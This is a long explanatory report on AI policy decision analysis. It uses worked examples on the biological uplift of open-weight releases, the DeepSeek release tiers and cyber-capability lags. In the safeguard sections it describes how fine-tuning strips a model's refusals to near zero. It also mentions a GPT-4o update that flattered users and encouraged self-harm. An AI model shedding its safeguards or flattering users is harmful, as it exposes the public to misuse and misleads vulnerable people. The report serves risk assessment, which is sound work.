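# What AI policy decisions turn on: the empirical questions behind open weights, compute thresholds, chip controls and slowdowns

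## How to tell which unknowns a policy decision turns on

Much of the public argument about AI policy is about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or when it will match human ability across the board. Governments and AI developers usually have narrower decisions to make, such as whether to license one shipment of chips or publish one particular model, and it isn't obvious that settling the broader questions would help. Decision analysis, a term that Howard and Matheson (1984) date to 1963 in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, deals with this kind of problem. Among other things, its practitioners ask which unknowns could change what a decision-maker ought to do.

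### Eight choices and the terms they need

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer adjusts by running the model on a great deal of data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (individual additions or multiplications). The finished model also needs computation each time someone asks it a question. This is called inference compute, and a developer can often get better answers from the same model by using more of it.

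With a closed model, users send text to the developer's system and get text back without seeing what happens in between. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter standard by also requiring the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units the model works on), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input.

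Three of the eight choices concern open weights. A developer must decide whether to publish a model that might give biological uplift, meaning that it makes a person better able to carry out harmful biological work. That choice depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws must decide whether to delay an open release so that defenders can repair those flaws before attackers have the same tool. A government must decide whether to ban open-weight models from abroad.

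Legislators have two decisions to make about frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their day. The first is whether training compute is a sensible way to identify the models that need regulating. If it is, the second is where to set the compute threshold, above which legal duties apply, and what else to measure.

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers, or require the seller to get a licence first. For AI, the most important goods are advanced chips. The United States government must decide which of them American firms may sell to China, and that decision depends in large part on the catch-up lag, the time a follower takes to reach a capability that the leader already has. It must also decide how much effort to put into stopping diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to users who are barred from having them.

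Besides acquiring chips, developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have made highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because the method needs an existing teacher, it can't directly push the frontier forward and helps followers more than leaders.

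The last choice is the broadest: whether governments or companies should slow the development of frontier models.

### Hinges and break-even values

An unknown quantity x is a hinge uncertainty for a choice between options a and b if, within the range of values that informed people defend, a is better at some values and b is better at others. If U(a, x) is how good the result of option a is when the unknown has the value x, this means that U(a, x) − U(b, x) changes sign within that range. The break-even value is the value of x at which the difference is zero.

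The words about informed people are needed because they limit the range of values to consider. Almost any unknown could reverse a choice if its value were extreme enough, so without that limit nearly every unknown would count as a hinge.

In an invented example, a government is considering a restriction that would itself do 10 units of harm. The restriction would halve the harm from a possible danger, which would be 1,000 units if the danger is real and zero if it isn't. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the total expected harm is 1,000p without the restriction and 10 + 500p with it. The two are equal when 500p = 10, so the restriction reduces expected harm when p exceeds 2%.

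Two advisers who put p at 1% and 5% disagree about what to do, even though their estimates are only four percentage points apart. Two others who put it at 10% and 30% are twenty points apart and will probably argue more, but both should want the restriction. The last column of the table, discussed below, gives the most that a conclusive answer would be worth.

| Probability that the danger is real | Expected loss without restriction | Expected loss with restriction | Better choice | Value of a conclusive answer |
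|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 | leave alone | 4.9 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | either | 9.8 |
| 3% | 30 | 25 | restrict | 9.7 |
| 5% | 50 | 35 | restrict | 9.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | restrict | 9.0 |
| 20% | 200 | 110 | restrict | 8.0 |
| 30% | 300 | 160 | restrict | 7.0 |

In medicine, this calculation dates from 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In the invented case, B is 490 (500 of harm avoided, less the cost of 10) and H is 10, so the threshold is again 1/50, or 2%. Only the ratio of B to H matters. If the harm avoided were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to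 0.2%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn of a mistake that would be easy to make in AI policy. Doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The probability and the outcome are then no longer independent, and the analyst counts the same thing twice. An AI policy analyst would make the same mistake by letting p stand for the probability of an attack, because a restriction is supposed to change that probability. The p in the formula has to be the probability of something the choice doesn't affect, such as a model being able to help people make a pathogen.

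A hinge is also different from what forecasters call a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. They looked for questions, usually answerable by 2030, that would most change each group's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the median estimate had moved from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

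That is discouraging for anyone who hopes for agreement about catastrophe, but a decision can require much less agreement. In the invented example, lowering the estimate from 30% to 10% is a big change of mind that leaves the choice the same, while lowering it from 2.5% to 1.5% reverses the choice. Disagreement still matters when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, as 0.12% and 20% would if they were estimates of the invented danger.

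### What an answer would be worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the theory of this in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted by Howard and Matheson. He objected that in Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication, the amount of information in a message depends only on probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either is equally informative by Shannon's measure. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for consequences.

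So he imagined a clairvoyant who offers, for a fee, to reveal the true value of an unknown before the decision-maker has to choose. The highest fee worth paying is what analysts now call the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[max U] − max E[U]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the truth before picking the best option, and E averages over what the truth might be. In the second, the decision-maker picks the option that is best on average, without learning the truth first.

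Suppose p, the chance that the danger is real, is 3%, and gains are measured relative to doing nothing. A government with a clairvoyant restricts only when the danger is real, so it gains 500 − 10 = 490 in 3% of cases, an average of 14.7. A government without one restricts in every case and gains an average of 500 × 0.03 − 10 = 5. The clairvoyant is therefore worth 14.7 − 5 = 9.7 at p = 3%, and 98 − 90 = 8 at p = 20%.

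A quicker calculation gives both numbers. In health economics, as *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains, EVPI combines the chance that the present decision is wrong with the loss if it is. At 3%, the government restricts and has a 97% chance of wasting 10, so the EVPI is 9.7. At 20%, it has an 80% chance of wasting 10, so the EVPI is 8. Below 2%, the government does nothing and has probability p of forgoing a gain of 490. An answer is worth most at the 2% break-even, where its value is 9.8.

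The advisers at 10% and 30% already agree on what to do, so they have no practical reason to settle their disagreement about the probability. Yet the first should be willing to pay up to 9 for a conclusive experiment, and the second up to 7, because the experiment would resolve a different unknown, which is whether the danger is real. Restriction is better by 490 if it is and worse by 10 if it isn't, so the decision depends on that fact for anybody who thinks both are possible. The decision depends on the probability only if the estimates people defend lie on both sides of 2%. A panel of experts that persuaded everyone to accept 20% would not change the decision, whereas an experiment that showed the danger to be imaginary would save the cost of the restriction.

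The size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to how much it matters. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Its costs could lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2, a range twice as wide. Knowing its costs before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96. Knowing the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company can use that knowledge to control whether it wins. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) rates value of information above other tests of a model's sensitivity for much the same reason. Value of information shows whether learning more could change the recommended decision, while a simpler test may show only that the calculated result changes.

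Real studies give imperfect information, so EVPI is a ceiling on what any study can be worth, and some studies are worth nothing. Suppose the government in the invented example can run a test that catches a real danger nine times in ten and raises a false alarm one time in ten. At p = 3%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.3%, the government drops the restriction, and the test is worth about 7.3. At p = 20%, a clean result lowers the probability only to 2.7%, which is still above the break-even, so the government restricts whatever the result and the test is worth nothing. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) similarly proves that a small piece of information about the chance of a loss has no value to someone whose risk is low enough that they aren't buying insurance. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about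 medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to affect what happens to the patient.

Timing also matters because some decisions can't be reversed. A government can lift a restriction if the risks turn out to be smaller than feared, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A study published after an open release is too late for that decision, though it may help with the next one.

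### Facts and values

People can agree on every number and still choose differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in the threshold by multiplying the harm of treatment by a factor for how heavily the patient weighs it against the harm of the disease. Changing that factor moves the break-even point even when the facts are the same.

Suppose two officials both put p at 1.5%. One takes the costs and harms at face value, which puts the break-even at 2%, and so opposes the restriction. The other gives rare disasters double weight, which lowers the break-even to 1%, and so supports it. A better estimate of p might not bring them to agree, but learning for certain whether the danger is real would. People with other values could still disagree even then. Someone who gave the cost of the restriction more than fifty times its face value, perhaps because it limits a freedom they prize,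 would oppose it even if the danger were proved, so their decision doesn't depend on whether the danger is real.

It is hard to say how much of the disagreement about AI is of this second sort. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the roots of disagreements about existential risk from AI and attributed about 40% of them to different models of cause and effect, 26% to different forecasts and 11% to different values. This suggests that evidence could help with many of these disagreements. But these are shares of what people argue about, and a difference in values that seldom comes up can still decide a choice.

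### Four questions for a real case

In real decisions, U is not given. *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity* could compare managing a threat with doing nothing by a single measure, the gain in a species' chance of persisting. AI policy decisions involve safety, trade, research and national advantage, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. Most break-even values in AI policy will therefore be rough. A rough value is often enough, because the decision depends on whether the evidence falls above or below it.

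Four questions carry the method over to such cases.

1. What are the options? They have to be things that somebody with authority could actually do, and "do nothing" is normally among them.
2. What fact separates them? This is the candidate hinge, and it should be something that the choice itself doesn't alter.
3. What does the evidence say about that fact, and how wide is the range that informed people still defend?
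4. What finding would reverse the choice? If the supporters of an option can name one, researchers know what to look for. If they can't, either the evidence is already well clear of the break-even or the disagreement is about values, and a further study of that fact won't change the decision.

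## How much biological capability an open-weight release adds

A developer that has trained a model that is good at biology must decide whether to publish the weights or keep the model closed, at least for now.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, makes a strong case for publishing model weights. Outsiders can check an open model for flaws and test its developer's claims. Some research into how models work needs the weights. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises by running the model there, and people can adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. Open weights also spread power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare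 and colleagues, 2026) for the view that these benefits may outweigh the extra risk.

The case for withholding a model's weights is that a biological attack could kill a very large number of people, and that the developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

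Which case is stronger for a particular model depends on the marginal risk. That risk depends largely on whether models help novices do real laboratory work, whether the same help is already available, whether safeguards still work after users modify the model, and whether other barriers, such as screening DNA orders, would stop an attack anyway.

### A formula for the added risk

An invented example shows how these facts combine. Let

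added annual risk = b(u − 1)s

Here b is the yearly chance of a serious biological attack if nobody had help from AI. The uplift, u, is the factor by which AI help multiplies that chance, so u = 1 means AI makes no difference. The share of AI-assisted misuse that depends on this release is s. If every would-be attacker could get the same help from another model, s would be zero and the release would add nothing, however capable the released model was.

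Suppose b is 0.1% and s is 10%. If u is 1.4, the release adds 0.1% × 0.4 × 10%, or 0.004% a year. If u is 2.62, it adds about 0.016%. (Both values of u come from a laboratory trial described below.)

| Share of misuse that depends on this release (s) | Added annual risk if u = 1.4 | Added annual risk if u = 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0008% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.004% | 0.016% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
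| 100% | 0.04% | 0.16% |

The added risk doubles if either s or u − 1 doubles. Going from the left column of results to the right multiplies the added risk by about four, while going from the top row to the bottom multiplies it by 50. Even a developer that knew u exactly would know little about the danger of its release without an estimate of s.

Suppose also that an attack would do 100,000 units of harm and that openness brings 10 units of benefit a year. With s at 10%, publishing adds 4 units a year of expected harm if u is 1.4 and about 16 if u is 2.62, so the developer should publish in the first case and hold back in the second. The added harm equals the benefit when (u − 1)s is 0.1, which means u = 2 if s is 10%, u = 1.2 if s is 50%, and u = 6 if s is 2%. Two people who agree about how much AI helps attackers can therefore still disagree about the release if they have different views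 of what else an attacker could use.

### Novices in the laboratory

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026). The trial gave 153 novices a set of tasks in a real laboratory and randomly assigned them to work with mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone. Among participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

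Those percentages amount to four people and five people. With counts this small, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so the models might have made success much less likely or nearly three times as likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

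They also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate can be above 1 even though slightly fewer people in the AI group finished the core sequence, because that group did better on four of the five tasks. But the interval includes 1, which means no effect, and the estimate is less trustworthy because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial instead of committing to it in advance.

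The trial does put a rough upper limit on how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices. If the models had made novices ten times as likely to finish the sequence, even a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it. This is useful because, before the trial, people had to infer the effect on laboratory work from written tests.

The trial can't show what later models do. It also reveals little about people with some scientific training, who might ask better questions and recognise bad answers, or about a group that keeps trying for years. Because it compared AI with the internet, the trial measured something like u and nothing like s. A developer deciding about a new open model needs to know how much it helps someone who already has the older ones.

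Putting 1.4 into the formula is also a problem because the trial measured uplift per task, whereas u is uplift per attack. Suppose an attack needs five steps, all of which must succeed, and AI independently multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. The chance of completing all five is then multiplied by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The two ends of the trial's interval would give factors of 0.2 and more than 120, so the trial can't settle the question.

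Gains on single tasks could just as well overstate the gain on a whole attack. If an attack includes a step that novices can't manage with or without AI, help with the other steps makes no difference to the outcome. Chances of success at different tasks also aren't independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them. In the trial, any gains on single tasks did not compound into more people finishing the sequence. However, u should include the effect of AI on how many people try, which no laboratory trial measures.

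### Written tests and developers' warnings

Models look much more dangerous in written tests than they did in that laboratory. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) consists of practical questions about virology lab work. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to fit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a closed model released in April 2025, scored about 44%.

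A test score like that shows that a model can supply knowledge that few people have. A novice still has to know what to ask, notice when an answer doesn't match what they see in the lab, and do the physical work. Even on written tests, models perform unevenly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had tuned to be as capable as possible in biology. The tuned model surpassed human experts on a test with long written answers but was much worse than them at finding errors in experimental protocols.

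Several companies nonetheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system it released in 2025, as High.

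"Could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "found", and it is compatible with the trial. Being unable to exclude an uplift of 2 reflects much the same uncertainty as a trial interval that reaches 2.62. The same uncertainty may still justify different actions. Adding filters to a closed model burdens its developer relatively little, and the developer can loosen them later, so this precaution can be justified even if the probability of danger is low. Withholding weights deprives outsiders of all the benefits that Tse and colleagues list, so it requires better evidence of danger. However, publication is irreversible, which is a reason to wait until the evidence improves.

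### What gpt-oss added

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. Wallace and colleagues argued that the released version's refusal rate on dangerous requests, which developers of open models had usually reported, was the wrong measure because a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore used OpenAI's best methods to remove the model's refusals and increase its ability in biology. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

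They then compared the result with two kinds of model. The first was a version of o3 without refusals, which represented the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High level. The second was the best competing open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
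|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | worse | clearly better |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio | about level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

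SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, finished its part of the work before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released, so its comparison does not include them.

The altered gpt-oss scored below o3, which suggests that it was not dangerous by OpenAI's own standard for novices. It scored only slightly above other open models, which suggests that s was small, because somebody who wanted help with biology in August 2025 could have downloaded a rival and got nearly as far. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was openly available but did not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. The company also considered how an attack might happen and which safeguards were available, but it gave more weight than in earlier releases to the difference between the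 new model and existing ones, because it would have no way to intervene afterwards.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same hostile training, which exaggerates the marginal risk because it sets the worst version of gpt-oss against ordinary versions of the others. On most of the tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without web browsing.

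Other features of the study make the answer less certain. It had no human participants, and nobody knows how to convert three to five points on a written test into a change in the chance of an attack. The company that wanted to publish the model also ran the study, although four of the eight biology tests came from SecureBio. Most importantly, the result applies to August 2025. The same method could give a very different answer for a model that passed the High level when no open rival came near it. Both u and s would then be large, and the argument that supported releasing gpt-oss would count against releasing that model.

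### Whether safeguards survive

A published model's biological knowledge would matter much less if the model kept refusing dangerous requests whatever users did to it. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping the model's general abilities intact. Casper and colleagues report that people have already disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further. In their view, anyone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can hope for is to make the work sufficiently burdensome.

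The developer of a closed model can also defend against misuse by filtering inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious patterns of use and banning customers. The filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave them out.

An open-weight release doesn't necessarily give every novice an unrestricted expert. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and technical expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Their point weakens over time, because once one person alters a model, others can download the altered copy. They also note that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data for ordinary purposes can accidentally weaken its guardrails.

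A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. A user can remove a refusal fairly easily, but to undo filtering they would have to teach the model something it never learned. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological risk. One of the filters needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but it also threw out many harmless documents, which is a drawback if the model is meant to be useful to biologists.

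OpenAI's results with data filtering were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biology data. They removed the refusals from both models and expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

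These results may be compatible. Halving some of the data is much milder than removing a subject, and a model may learn most of what it needs from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from the broader literature that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers an entire scientific domain, but not when it covers narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. They add that developers often don't disclose how much they filtered or what they spent on it, which makes their results hard to compare closely. Filtering also can't stop a model from reading a document a user gives it.

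The answer to the third question is mostly no for refusals and possibly yes for missing knowledge. If someone showed that a heavily filtered frontier model still lacked dangerous biological knowledge after a serious attempt to retrain it, and was still good at everything else, a developer could publish most of the model's value with little of the risk. That result would affect the decision to release weights more than another demonstration that refusals are easy to remove.

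### DNA-order screening and the experts' forecasts

An attacker needs materials as well as knowledge. Much modern biological work uses custom-made DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. A company that screens orders checks each one against the sequences of known dangerous organisms, and checks who the customer is, before shipping. Unlike the filters on a closed model, this screening stays in place when a developer publishes the weights.

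In the formula, screening reduces b, and the added risk falls in proportion. If compulsory screening stopped half of all attacks, with or without AI help, the 0.004% in the example would become 0.002%. Screening also gives governments a way to reduce biological risk without restricting models. The benefit depends on how many companies take part, since a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. Tse and colleagues call this kind of protection societal resilience, and it is one of four things they want developers to consider when deciding how much margin of safety a release needs. The other three are the environment in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it enables them to do.

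*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI models could match a top team of virologists on the *Virology Capabilities Test*. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept such models closed and protected them against attempts to trick them, and governments required screening of DNA orders.

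In the formula, these experts estimated b at 0.3% and u at about 5. If a release accounted for a tenth of the misuse, it would add 0.12% a year, thirty times the figure in the first example. Most of them expected models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but later testing indicated that o3 had reached it by April 2025.

The 1.5% is a forecast, not a measurement. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics to check it against, and the experts made it before Hong and colleagues had run their trial. The assumption they were given concerned a written test, and the trial suggests that such a test poorly predicts what novices can do by hand. An expert who learned of both results might keep the assumption and lower the forecast.

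The fall to 0.4% is probably the more useful finding, because it suggests that the experts saw the extra risk as largely preventable. But one of the measures behind the 0.4% was keeping the models closed, so publishing the weights would remove part of the protection. The figure doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain if governments required screening and developers published the weights anyway. If screening accounted for nearly all of the reduction, a government that enforced it could be fairly relaxed about open weights, but if it accounted for little, most of the reduction would depend on keeping the weights closed. A government's choice between the two policies depends on how much each contributes, so that is a better question to investigate than the overall probability of an epidemic.

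### Small risks that accumulate

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss a large cumulative increase. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises u by a tenth over what was available before. No single release looks alarming compared with the one before it, but together they multiply u by 1.1¹⁰, taking it from 1 to about 2.6. Every developer has applied the test honestly, yet the public faces a risk that none of them would have accepted in a single step.

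The problem is worse when two developers publish equally capable models in the same week. Each can correctly claim that its own release made no difference because the other model was available, but users would not have had this help if neither model had been released.

The reply is that a developer controls only its own release. If the other nine release their models, the tenth prevents very little harm by withholding its own, and perhaps none for long if somebody else will publish an equivalent model within months, but the public loses all the benefits of that developer's openness. Attributing the combined risk of all ten releases to each developer would count the same harm ten times.

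That is a good reply for a developer acting alone, but a much weaker one for a government, whose rules can apply to many developers at once. For a rule that covers all ten releases, s is the share of misuse that depends on them together, which may be large even when the share for each is close to zero. The developer and the government can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake. How far the government's s exceeds the developer's depends on how many of the relevant developers the government can regulate.

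A developer can also address this problem by comparing a new model with what was available at a fixed date, or by setting an absolute level of danger that it won't exceed, regardless of what its competitors have published. The comparison with o3 in OpenAI's study served a similar purpose, because OpenAI had assessed o3 against a fixed standard.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its capable open-weight models, published *DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要*, a summary of its policy for managing systemic risks from AI. The policy combines both kinds of test. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers, which depend on how an unreleased model compares with those already available.

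| Tier | Capability in the relevant area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier of closed models | further analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | level with or above the frontier | committee approval, and a written record showing a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

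The red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. It assesses four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns a tier for each area separately rather than going by a model's overall ranking. This is sensible for biology, because a model could trail its rivals in most respects and still lead them in biological capability.

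DeepSeek also decides separately whether to publish a model's weights and whether to offer it as a service, so approval for its website or programming interface doesn't extend to the weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). It tests every candidate for open release without its online service's protections, since the published weights won't include them. If DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. DeepSeek has not said that any particular model will stay closed, and it remains committed to open weights in general.

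The first tier is a marginal-risk test. When a stronger open model already exists, s should be small, and DeepSeek requires relatively little. The boundary between L1 and L2 also partly addresses the accumulation problem, because any DeepSeek model that would raise the open frontier, even slightly, is subject to the red lines.

The policy deals with only part of the problem because the boundary between L1 and L2 moves. If a competitor with no such policy publishes a stronger model in the spring, a DeepSeek model that would have been in L2 can drop to L1 by the summer. This is correct from DeepSeek's point of view, since the help has become available elsewhere, but for the public it means that the least cautious developer of open models sets the standard for the others.

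In the third tier, the comparison is with closed frontier models. One with good safeguards doesn't make dangerous help available to everyone, so matching it is no reason to think that s is small. In fact, s may be large, because releasing the weights would give attackers open access to help they could previously get only through a guarded service. DeepSeek reverses the burden of proof for this tier and permits release only if the evidence shows a margin of safety. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a proposal from a European think tank, similarly argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues also want developers of open models to set lower warning levels than developers of closed models, who can rely on restricted access to reduce some of the risk.

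Some of the policy is less demanding than it sounds. Switching off the filters around a model is a milder test than retraining the model itself, as OpenAI did, so a developer that stopped there would underestimate what users can do. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage (quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*). The committee that approves releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy and technical teams. It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The record required for an L3 release is internal, so outsiders can't check whether the margin was adequate. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interest conflict.

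The policy is still a considerable change. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model a year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the documentation didn't mention any safety testing. The company may have done some. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in September 2025, citing a source, that DeepSeek evaluated such risks internally, but the company had published nothing that others could examine. This wasn't unusual. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety results.

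For biology, it will be hard to show that a model is safely below a red line. DeepSeek's committee needs an estimate of how much the model would help somebody carry out an attack, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows how uncertain such an estimate can be even with 153 participants doing laboratory work. A more useful trial for this decision would give one group the new model, with its refusals removed, and the other group the best open model already available. This would directly measure how much more the new model helps than existing open models do, which the developer needs to know before release. The developer would have to run the trial before then, with several hundred participants.

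## Whether delaying an open release gives cyber defenders useful time

The developer of a model with strong hacking skills can give defenders the model first and publish the weights later, once they have fixed many of the vulnerabilities it finds. This option exists because defenders can repair software, and it hardly exists in biology. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, or try to remove the model's offensive abilities before publishing them.

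A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a program or technique that uses it, and a patch is a change that fixes it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. At the end of August the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities.

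Whether Z.ai should have waited longer depends on how soon someone else would have published an equivalent model and how much defenders would have fixed in the meantime.

### How soon an equivalent model would appear

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a new open one. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the date when a closed model first reached its score. This measures how long ago closed models reached that score. The best closed model on date D may be much further ahead.

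Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated for the research organisation Epoch AI that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap is eight points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results into a single measure of capability. That is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

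A general index may be a poor guide to hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, only on cyber tasks. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and then attacked simulated computer networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by four to seven months, whereas leading open-weight models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the corporate network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

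| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | the best available since January 2026 | general | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | attack on the corporate network | at least 7 months |

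AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they include no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. However, *How far behind are open models* presents evidence that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost a factor of two, which suggests a longer lag.

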